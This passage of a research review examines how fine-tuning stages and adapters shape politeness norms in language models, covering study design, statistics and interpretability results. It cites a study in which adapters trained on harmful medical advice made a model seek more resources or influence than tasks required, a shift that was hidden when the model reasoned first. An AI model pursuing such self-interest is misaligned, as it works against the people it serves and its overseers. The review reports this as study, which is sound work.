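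Understanding and production need separate tests because language models can do well at one and less well at the other. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave models and people scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion of, say, a presentation. When picking from eight fixed replies, the larger models mostly matched human preferences fairly well. Like people, they preferred "it wasn't terrible" to "it was bad" when the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind. When models wrote their own replies, they kept hedging and softening even when the speaker had loved the presentation, whereas people cut back on such wording. A multiple-choice test alone would have missed this difference. Fine-tuning could likewise change which replies a model picks without changing how it writes its own, or the reverse.

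When a model is told to be blunt, comparing the adapted model with the original under the same instruction is more informative than testing the adapted model alone. If the original then treats friends and professors alike while the adapted model still softens its requests to professors, the new weighting has survived the instruction. If the adapted model is blunt with everybody, that is weak evidence about how deep the change goes, because a polite person can also be blunt on request.

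A change that disappears in one setting may still be present in the weights. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained LoRA adapters on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the models became more self-interested on unrelated questions, meaning that they sought more resources or influence than a task required. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. With an adapter whose training answers were 75% harmful, it gave about as many acceptable answers as a control when it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 percentage points lower than the control. Self-interest is very different from politeness, but an experimenter who tested politeness only with reasoning on could also miss a change that was still in the weights.

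In a last comparison, the experimenter uses the original model without an adapter, puts a few examples of the desired behaviour in its prompt, and gives it the same scenarios. If the prompt works as well as training, the adapter has probably made the model do by default something it could already do, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Prompts can have strong effects. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated how models balance being informative against being kind when they comment on someone's cake or poem. Telling a model which goal to pursue changed this balance predictably, and by more than the same goals changed it in people.

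But prompting doesn't always reproduce the effect of training. Kaplan filled the conversation with 100 examples of harmful medical advice, written as if Qwen had given it, and found little or no increase in self-interest with reasoning on. Training on 6,000 harmful answers had lowered the score by 12 points, also with reasoning on. When a prompt doesn't reproduce the effect, the adapter may have added something new, or the prompt may just have contained too few examples.

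### Controls

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to what the examples teach. Kaplan therefore compared each harmful adapter with one trained for the same amount on correct answers to the same medical questions. Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 79% after fine-tuning on correct advice. The test had only 35 requests, so the drop could be chance, but if the baseline had been the original model, the whole drop would have been attributed to the harmful content.

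For politeness, the nearest equivalent is an adapter trained only on rewordings, which keep the strategy of each original request but change the formula, for example from "could you" to "would you mind". This adapter should not change the intercept or slopes. If it changes them as much as the main adapter does, the main adapter's effect did not come from its examples of when to be polite.

Another useful control is an adapter trained on the opposite norm. If the main adapter is trained to make a model blunter with friends, the control is trained on the same scenarios to make it softer with them. The two should shift the slope for distance in opposite directions. If both shift it the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the topics or the training itself.

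The training examples should also match in length. A longer reply has more room for apologies and reasons, so an adapter that makes a model wordier will raise its count of supportive moves even if the model has learned nothing about politeness. Kaplan controlled for length in a second training set, on financial advice, by having another model write prudent answers that matched the risky ones in length and tone. The test should also control for length, either by setting a limit in the prompt or by comparing replies of similar length.

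Finally, native speakers should rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They should judge whether each reply would be appropriate from a particular speaker to a particular hearer, because general preference is a poor measure of norms. When Zhao and Hawkins asked people which of two replies they preferred, people chose the model's over the human's 66% of the time, even though the models hedged where humans would not. The preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in their mix of politeness strategies.

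Raters will not all agree. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked raters from eight countries to choose the most suitable of five replies ranging across a style, for instance from proud to humble. For each country, the researchers accepted a range around the average choice that would cover the middle half of answers if these followed a bell curve. If the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, that range runs from 2.33 to 3.67. This is a sensible way to allow for disagreement, but three raters per country are too few to set the range precisely.

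### How many scenarios

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so two sets of answers may differ even when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan measured this variation by sampling each model twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. An experimenter can measure the same variation for requests before looking for any effect of an adapter.

The number of scenarios needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose the aim is to distinguish a model that is direct 60% of the time from one that is direct 80% of the time. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A common formula for the number of answers from each model is

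$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.6, $p_2$ is 0.8 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.7. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. The result is 81.2, so each model needs about 82 independent scenarios.

A change of slope is a difference between two differences, and all four percentages contribute error. With $n$ answers behind it, an estimated log-odds has a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$. For Adapter B, three of the four percentages are 80% or 20%, which give $6.25/n$ each, and the 60% gives $4.17/n$. The total is $22.9/n$. The slope changes by 0.98, so

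$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 22.9}{0.98^2} \approx 187.$$

That means 187 small requests and 187 large ones, each answered with and without the adapter, for a total of 748 answers. The simpler comparison took 164 answers. An experimenter who balances all three variables across the 374 scenarios can also use them to estimate the slopes for power and distance.

Adapter B is a fairly easy case, because it affects small requests and leaves large ones alone. Most adapters would probably affect both to different degrees. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* calculates how much data it takes to detect such differences. If a treatment has an effect of 40 in one group and 0 in the other, the difference between the groups takes no more data to detect than the average effect. With effects of 30 and 10 it takes four times as much data, and with 25 and 15 it takes sixteen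 times as much. In that last case, a study with 80% power to detect the average effect would have only 10% power to detect the difference, and its significant results would overstate the difference more than threefold on average.

These figures assume independent scenarios. Six paraphrases of a request for lecture notes, or translations of it into six languages, amount to little more than one scenario. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct margin of error was three times as wide as the one that treated every question as independent. On a test that repeats the same maths problems in many languages, it was nearly twice as wide. Kaplan therefore used six paraphrases of each self-interest question but treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit. Using the same scenarios before and after training,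 however, usually reduces the amount of data needed, because scenarios that make one version of a model direct tend to make the other direct too.

Sampling several answers to each scenario makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, four answers per question halve the variance of the average score, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The benefit may be smaller for politeness. Zhao and Hawkins sampled 30 answers to each multiple-choice scenario and found that models usually picked the same option almost every time, while people's choices were more varied.

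Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next token. If the first word determines the strategy, and every scenario of a given size has the odds in the table, then the original model, the model with Adapter A and the model with Adapter B would all be direct in every small request and in no large ones.

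Experimenters also need to test the change of slope directly. The statistics blog Data Colada describes a common error, in which researchers find a significant effect in one condition but not in another and conclude that the effects differ. Suppose an experimenter tests Adapter A with enough scenarios for 80% power on small requests and 80% on large ones. If the true shift is the same for both, the chance that exactly one result is significant is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. In those cases, an experimenter who made this error would mistake a default shift for a change in context weighting.

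## Which norms does a model already have, and which training stage put them there?

A model already has norms of politeness before an adapter changes it, so an experimenter has to know those norms to interpret the change. Comparing a finished assistant with people shows what the norms are, but tracing them to a training stage requires copies of the same model from each stage.

### How assistants compare with people

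Chen, Li and Ye (2024), in *A feasibility study for the application of AI-generated conversations in pragmatic analysis*, ran a study similar to the CCSARP on a language model. They took 74 scenarios from earlier studies of speech acts and had ChatGPT write two short dialogues for each. Students at a British university wrote 82 dialogues for the same scenarios. Because the paper appeared in early 2024, its results describe an early version of ChatGPT.

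ChatGPT and the students used nearly the same request strategies in similar proportions. The share of query preparatories ("could you") differed by 0.75 percentage points and the share of grounders by about 3, though ChatGPT added more compliments such as "that is very kind of you". Refusals differed more, with ChatGPT more often expressing gratitude and empathy and the students more often apologising. When students later guessed who had written each dialogue, they were right in 93 of 115 judgements about human dialogues and 127 of 252 about ChatGPT's, the latter no better than chance.

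ChatGPT clearly had the usual English forms, but the comparison is weaker evidence of whether it knew when to use them. Chen and colleagues pooled the strategies across all scenarios, which could hide a difference in how the two groups treated professors and friends. Their instructions also told the writers how the characters felt, such as apologetic or annoyed, which made some of the choices that would otherwise have depended on the writers' norms.

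Zhao and Hawkins systematically varied a speaker's opinion and goal across 208 scenarios in which someone asks for feedback on their work. The speaker privately rates the work from zero to three hearts, and wants to be informative, kind or both, or has no stated goal. The team collected free replies from 156 people and three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct), and labelled the politeness strategies using Brown and Levinson's categories. As the ratings rose, both people and models used more positive politeness, such as praise and encouragement. But the models kept hedging even about work the speaker loved, so a regression of hedging on rating would have a flatter slope for models than for people. This can mislead users, who can't tell whether "your analysis seems reasonably sound" is faint criticism or the model's ordinary way of approving.

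Models also vary less than people. Tantucci and Sparvoli argue that AI dialogue repeats normative behaviour and lacks the variety of real conversation. In Zhao and Hawkins's data, a simple classifier identified which of the four goals a reply served about 70% of the time for models but only about 40% for people. Models therefore seem to express kindness in a more standard way than people do.

Evidence on how assistants respond to status is mixed. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) simulates conversations between people of unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher. In most of the models, each character adopted the other's style, but the junior characters did not adapt significantly more than the senior ones. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests how newer models, such as Qwen 3.5, respond to factual errors. They contradicted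 an error outright less often when the user was seeking information than when the user asked them to check the claim, and some corrected it indirectly or added praise instead. In every model, the rate of pushback depended on the user's role and on the source of the error. Current assistants therefore adjust their directness to the listener in at least one respect.

### What base models can already do

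Yu and colleagues compared 22 model versions, made up of six models at all three training stages and four Qwen-3 models after pretraining only. GPT-4o drafted the test items, each with a situation, an opening line and two replies that mean roughly the same thing. In one item, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" on a Friday evening. In one reply the speaker admits to slacking off lately, and the other reply is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The tested model must explain what the speaker of one reply intends and why somemight prefer that reply to the other. Three researchers checked all 1,298 drafts and kept the 650 that all three approved. Swapping the two replies in each item doubled the total to 1,300. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' explanations out of 10 against the approved ones.

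Among base models, both more pretraining text and greater size appeared to help. Qwen-3 1.7B, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48, while OLMo-2 7B, about four times as large but pretrained on only 4 trillion, scored 6.13. Yu and colleagues also repeated a 2023 test in which models decide whether an indirect answer means yes or no. OLMo-2 7B was right 71.7% of the time before any assistant training. In the original study, GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, had been right 57.7% of the time, which led to the view that base models understand little about indirect answers.

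Zhao and Hawkins gave base and instruct versions of the same models a multiple-choice task that tests how they choose a reply rather than how they explain one. The options combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The table gives the rank correlation between how often models and people picked each option, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
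|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Assistant training raised the correlation by at most 0.07, while moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter one raised it by more than 0.5. Zhao and Hawkins conclude that models with 70 billion parameters or more reproduce the main human effects. But size does not guarantee a high correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose size is not public, reached only 0.41.

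Even the large models sometimes softened their criticism when the speaker's only goal was to be informative. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that this may come from training models to be "helpful and harmless". Results in their appendix give some reason to doubt this, because Llama-3.1-70B already matched people better on one goal than the other before assistant training. By Pearson correlation, the base version matched people much less well on the informative goal (0.36) than on the kind one (0.79), and the instruct version had a similar gap (0.46 and 0.88). By rank correlation, both versions matched people better on the informative goal.

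Base models also adopt the style of the person they are talking to. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measures how closely replies match the other speaker's use of pronouns, articles and similar words. A base Llama 3 model with a billion parameters matched the other speaker significantly more closely than people did in six of nine word classes. We would expect this from a system trained to continue a text in keeping with what came before. A model may therefore sound deferential simply because the user does.

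### A direction for rudeness

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token the model reads or writes. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait. The team studied evil, sycophancy, humour and impoliteness, and defined impoliteness as a rude or hostile tone.

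To find the direction for impoliteness, they proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They gave the model two descriptions of a character, one rude and one the opposite, and had it write what the character would do in various situations. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, but they can continue a story.
2. A second model discarded any text that was incoherent or failed to show the intended trait.
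3. They averaged the activations at one layer over the rude texts ($\bar h^+$) and over the opposite ones ($\bar h^-$), and subtracted: $v = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-$.
4. They added the result to the activations while the model answered new, neutral questions, and measured whether its answers became ruder.

The last step, called steering, uses the formula

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

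Dividing $v$ by its length leaves only its direction. Here $\mu$ is the average size of the activations in the model being steered, so the coefficient $c$ sets the size of the push as a fraction of that average. This makes pushes at different stages of training comparable.

In the publicly released copies of OLMo-3-7B from throughout pretraining, usable directions first appeared after about 0.22% of the training tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text. Traits developed at different rates, and humour was still barely detectable at the end of pretraining. In Apertus-8B, the team found directions in the earliest available copy, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

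The directions found early in pretraining only roughly matched the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They could still steer the finished instruct model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that assistant training adjusts how strongly a trait shows but does not create it.

That conclusion answers only part of the question about politeness. A blunt "Close the window" to a sister is direct without being hostile, so a direction for rudeness doesn't capture directness. The vectors for impoliteness and evil also changed in parallel during pretraining, which suggests that the model's representations of the two overlap. Steering adds the same vector whoever the listener is, so it can shift the model's default but can't test how the model weighs context. A model could have a clear direction for rudeness without representing when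 a command is acceptable.

### What SFT and preference training change

The same experiment gives the best evidence on where an assistant's polite tone comes from. After SFT, steering OLMo-3 towards impoliteness had less effect than before, while steering towards the other three traits had more. The effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only after DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the drop in impoliteness to the polite style of the example replies used in SFT. This fits how SFT works, since a model that imitates thousands of courteous replies will learn courtesy even if nobody intended to teach it.

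Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare explanations from different training stages. For five of the six models, it chose the SFT version's explanation over the base version's in 61% to 74% of comparisons. The exception was OLMo-2 32B, whose base version won 57% of the time. The DPO version beat the SFT version for all six models, winning 55% to 92% of comparisons.

The judge also had to give one of three reasons for each win: the better explanation recognised the speaker's intention, explained a device such as irony, or showed sociopragmatic knowledge, which is awareness of roles, relationships and what suits the situation. Recognising the intention was the most common reason at both stages, but sociopragmatic knowledge became a more common reason after DPO.

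The base and DPO versions of OLMo-2 7B explained one item differently. In it, a painter with his hands full asks his brother, "Can you move the ladder?", and the brother says he'll get it out of the way right now. The base version explained that the brother was willing to help, but misread the alternative reply, "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now", as perhaps not an offer of help. The DPO version explained that the alternative dwells on the oversight first, so the brother's quicker reply suits someone who wants to seem reliable and considerate.

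Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that preference training makes models more sensitive to social context. That is plausible, because preference pairs indicate which of two answers to the same prompt is preferred. But GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so a model may also have scored better by sounding more like those assistants. Human raters did agree fairly well with the judge on a sample of 150 comparisons. One organisation carried out the later training of all six models, so the pattern may also be specific to its training method.

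In conversation, preference training can have the opposite effect. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied how people make sure they understand each other, which linguists call grounding. They counted how often people and models asked what someone meant, asked a follow-up question or acknowledged what someone said. They had models write the expert's next turn in transcripts of emotional support, teaching and persuasion, then compared it with what the expert had said. In the support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People gave a simple acknowledgement, such as "I see", in 13% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 1%.

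To find the cause, the team trained Mistral 7B and saved ten copies each during SFT and DPO. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the model and the human expert agreed on which act to perform at each point, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. Agreement did not change with more SFT, but it fell with more DPO for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

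At least one of these acts became more common after DPO. Mistral acknowledged the other speaker in 12% of turns after SFT, close to the human rate, and in 19% after DPO, but its agreement with people about when to do it fell from 0.27 to 0.19. DPO therefore raised the model's default rate of acknowledgment and weakened the influence of context on when it acknowledged. In a separate set of Llama 7B models, DPO lowered the rate of these acts by 12% on average and also reduced agreement with people about when to use them.

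Shaikh and colleagues found a likely reason in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they used for Mistral. In it, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones, so training on these pairs taught the model that asking is usually the worse choice. The result therefore reflects the dataset as much as DPO, since training on pairs that reward a well-timed question should have the opposite effect.

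Instructions changed how often the model asked questions more easily than when it asked them. When researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions and show empathy, its follow-up questions rose to 42% of turns, well above the human rate. Its agreement with people on when to ask those questions rose from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two people, but agreement on clarifying questions stayed at about chance.

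These models are now old, and no later study appears to have repeated the stage-by-stage experiment on current ones. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) extends the list of acts to cover the user's side of the conversation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) still starts from the shortage of grounding acts, and warns that a clarifying question may make users feel understood and so check the answer less carefully.

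### Where the habits probably come from

| Habit | Probable source | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising why a speaker chose a softer or blunter reply | Pretraining, improved by SFT and DPO | GPT models wrote the reference answers and judged the results |
| Softening criticism as people do | Pretraining, in large models | The task offered only eight replies |
| A polite tone by default | SFT | The evidence comes from steering, and "impolite" included hostility |
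| Asking and acknowledging at the wrong moments | Preference training | The models had 7 billion weights and the data discouraged questions |
| Hedging when praise would do | Unknown | Only finished assistants wrote free replies |
| Adjusting to the listener's power | Unknown | The studies tested simulated characters or corrections of fact |

It isn't known which training stage produced the two habits that matter most for context weighting. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that assistant training causes the excess hedging, but their free-reply task included no base models. Preference training is an obvious candidate because raters liked the models' replies better than people's, but it isn't clear that they were rewarding the hedges.

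An experimenter could settle much of this by testing OLMo-3, which has checkpoints available from every training stage. Giving each checkpoint the same DCT scenarios, with a few example answers in the prompt to help the base model, would show at which stage the model's requests start to depend on power, distance and imposition. The answer might hold only for English, the main language of these studies. Models do badly at Persian taarof, and Hindi and Bengali honorifics require choices that English does not.

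## Does fine-tuning add anything new or select what pretraining left?

The experiments with persona vectors suggested that assistant training adjusts how strongly traits such as rudeness show but doesn't create them. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a similar claim about almost everything an assistant can do. If it holds for politeness, an adapter selects one of the many norms in the pretraining text and makes it the default.

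### One thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *LIMA* that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment (their word for turning it into an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains many ways of answering a question, from forum jokes to encyclopedia entries, and on this view alignment picks one of them.

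If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant, and many of the handwritten ones began by acknowledging the question. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

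When the team trained a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat. But adding just 30 conversations to the 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in live conversation from 45% to 76%. The team took this as a sign that the base model could already converse.

The results were weaker where the model had to judge a situation. Only 13 of the training examples showed how to respond to a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the bad intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food, it suggested a drug and how to give it.

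### What more examples add

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected that preference ratings mostly measure style. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasingly large sets of examples and measured accuracy on tasks such as mathematics, coding and multi-step questions. Accuracy $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task.

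They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set, which for mathematics held 7,500 problems. The hypothesis was therefore a much better description of how the models learned the format of an answer than of how they learned to get it right.

Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the same answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of comparisons. General preference is therefore a poor measure of mathematical skill, as it is of politeness norms.

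The team's second objection was that fine-tuning can add knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3's training data ended. One question was who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a harder one was who that artist's father was. They then trained two models on the events, the base model and a copy they had first trained to reason in steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

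| Model | Direct questions, before and after | Two-step questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8, then 65 | 12, then 37 |
| Trained to reason first | 32, then 81 | 27, then 55 |

Both models clearly learned something that pretraining could not have supplied. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts, but these figures are weaker evidence for that. The model trained to reason started ahead, and it gained 28 points on two-step questions, while the base model gained 25. The difference was much larger when the researchers put the event in the prompt, with gains of 44 and 22 points.

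Following a politeness norm involves both format and judgement. A model might need few examples to adopt the formula "would you mind", but it could need many more to judge when a favour is large enough to call for it. No one has measured the two learning curves for requests, and an experiment that stopped at 100 examples might miss the slower learning of when to use the formula.

### What the output layer can do alone

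To measure how much of alignment is superficial, researchers need a definition of the word. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by restyling its tokens, without any change to how it processes the text before them. They isolated it in four steps:

1. They took a base Llama 2 model and froze every layer except the last, the output layer. This layer multiplies the model's final internal state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to give each possible next token a score.
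2. They gave the base model and its aligned chat version the same text, and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next token.
3. They added a correction $\Delta W$ to the output layer, so that the scores became $(W + \Delta W)h$, and trained it to bring the base model's probabilities closer to the chat version's. They copied the chat version, instead of training on new examples, to avoid introducing knowledge from elsewhere.
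4. They tested the corrected model and calculated how much of the chat version's improvement it had reproduced.

These are the results for the model with 7 billion weights.

| Test | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
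| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Across this model and a 13-billion-parameter one, the new output layer reproduced 58% of the gain on mathematics, 78% of the gain on truthfulness, and all of the gain on safety and toxicity. The two original versions differed most in about the first ten tokens of a reply, and the correction removed nearly all of that difference.

One of the maths problems shows how changing the style of the first tokens can change the content that follows. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by the number of dozens, but added the results wrongly and got $894. The chat version correctly answered $694. Chen and colleagues treat the new opening as style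 and the addition as deeper knowledge, but the new opening also led the model to multiply, which the base model had failed to do.

The opening of a request matters in the same way, because "Could" and "Close" commit the speaker to different strategies. The correction to the output layer could even make that choice depend on the listener. Suppose the final state is $h = h_0 + P u$, where $P$ is the listener's power and $u$ is the direction in which the model represents it. Let $v$ be the row of $\Delta W$ for "Could" minus the row for "Close". The log-odds of starting with "Could" instead of "Close" then change by

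$$v \cdot h = v \cdot h_0 + P\,(v \cdot u).$$

The first term is a default shift because it is the same for every listener, and the second is a change in context weighting because it grows with power. Both are superficial by Chen and colleagues' definition if the base model already represents power in its final state. This follows from the algebra, but no one has tested it on requests.

### Counting the bits

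Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what the last layer can reach. They ask instead how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it has access to the model:

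$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. No procedure can find the shortest program for certain, so the team looked for short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits:

1. They wrote programs that adapt a base model in one of three ways. A program could contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, contain the weights of a finished adapter, or contain a prompt.
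2. They compressed the examples and prompts, using the model itself to do so, and for some adapters they reduced the precision of the stored numbers.
3. They counted the bits in each program. The model's own weights and standard software libraries did not count.
4. They ran each program on test questions and kept the best score at each length.

A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of uncompressed text) raised OLMo-3 32B to 72.2% on school maths problems. None of the base models tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4%, and much larger ones brought no substantial improvement. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

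This definition partly resolves the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues, because a short program may be enough to do a task well even when doing it as well as possible takes a much longer one. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, is an extreme case. Its base version reached its best maths score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After assistant training, the best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than 10,000 bits made little further difference. Assistant training therefore made good performance possible with a far shorter program. But part of the effect may be specific to this test, because the developers had included its training problems in SmolLM3's assistant training.

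By this measure, a politeness norm could be superficial and still depend closely on the situation. "Soften every request" takes 160 bits at eight bits a character, and "Soften requests to superiors only" takes 264. The first instruction shifts the model's default and the second changes how it weighs context, but both are tiny programs for a model that can tell who is a superior.

### Representation and readout

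A model may contain the information that an answer needs and still not use it. Its representation of a text is the information in its internal states, and its readout is how its answer uses that information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether assistant training changes the representation or the readout. The study asked six pairs of base and post-trained models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI.

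For the representation, Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input and predict who wrote the text. For the readout, the study compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answers "AI" and "human". Both can be scored by drawing one AI text and one human text at random and asking how often the AI text gets the higher score for "AI". Laubrock converted this proportion, the AUC, into a measure of sensitivity:

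$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC}),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A proportion of 50% is chance and gives 0, 83% gives about 1.35, and a negative value means that the model tends to order the texts the wrong way round.

Like a slope in the equation for directness, $d'$ is unaffected by a default shift, such as a lean towards "human" for every text.

The probes had a median $d'$ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance and sometimes below it. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by a further 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and where developers had released copies from each training stage, most of the fall came during SFT. The information was simple enough that a classifier using only word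 frequencies did at least as well as the probes.

Post-training could also improve a readout. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes identified the true statements perfectly in every base model, but the answers from base Apertus 8B had a $d'$ of −0.88, apparently because it ignored the "not". After SFT, $d'$ reached the maximum of 4.54. The model's SFT data contained roughly 2,000 true-or-false judgements, while a search found no questions about whether an AI had written a text. This fits the idea that training improves the readouts it has examples of, but two datasets are too few to establish it.

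Laubrock therefore trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for the OLMo 2 7B base model, all on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some adapters were also trained on about 2,000 judgements of who had written a German news article, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the average $d'$ of the answers over three training runs.

| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct news labels | With random news labels |
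|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Trained on correct labels, the model ordered about 94% of pairs of newspaper segments correctly, but only 34% of pairs of chat messages. Probes could still identify whether a human or an AI wrote each chat message about as well as before. The adapter had taught the model to use the features that distinguish AI from human news, and in chat messages those features indicate the opposite source. Laubrock checked this with a probe trained on news in the base model. Its scores for individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

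This is the closest of these experiments to light fine-tuning for politeness, and it suggests a risk. If an adapter is trained on office emails in which people address their superiors by title, the model may learn to soften requests whenever a title appears, and then write stiffly to a friend who is jokingly called "Professor". This could happen even if the base model represents the friendship well.

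Training on the 20,000 conversations, about 2% of the developers' original SFT data, left the answers close to the base model's. The experiment therefore did not explain why sensitivity fell after the developers' own SFT. Training a light adapter does not necessarily produce a smaller version of the changes that full assistant training produces.

### Which layers carry the change

To find where fine-tuning changes a model, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, putting the first 8 base layers under SFT upper layers restored the base model's sensitivity on textbook summaries. In OLMo 2 it took the first 16. The weights responsible were therefore in the early layers, whereas the effects of a change in style alone might be confined to the last layers, near the output. However, only these two models had suitable copies,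 and some combined models did better or worse than both of the versions they came from, so the method locates the change only roughly.

Laubrock also swapped internal states at chosen places in the prompt. From layer 14 upward, swapping the text's own states made no difference, while swapping those of the question and answer cue after it transferred most or all of the change. This supports the view that training alters the readout. In lower layers, the text's states sometimes mattered too. In Apertus, they carried part of the change in authorship judgements. For negated statements in OLMo 2, inserting the SFT model's states for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In that case, fine-tuning had changed how the model represented a sentence containing "not".

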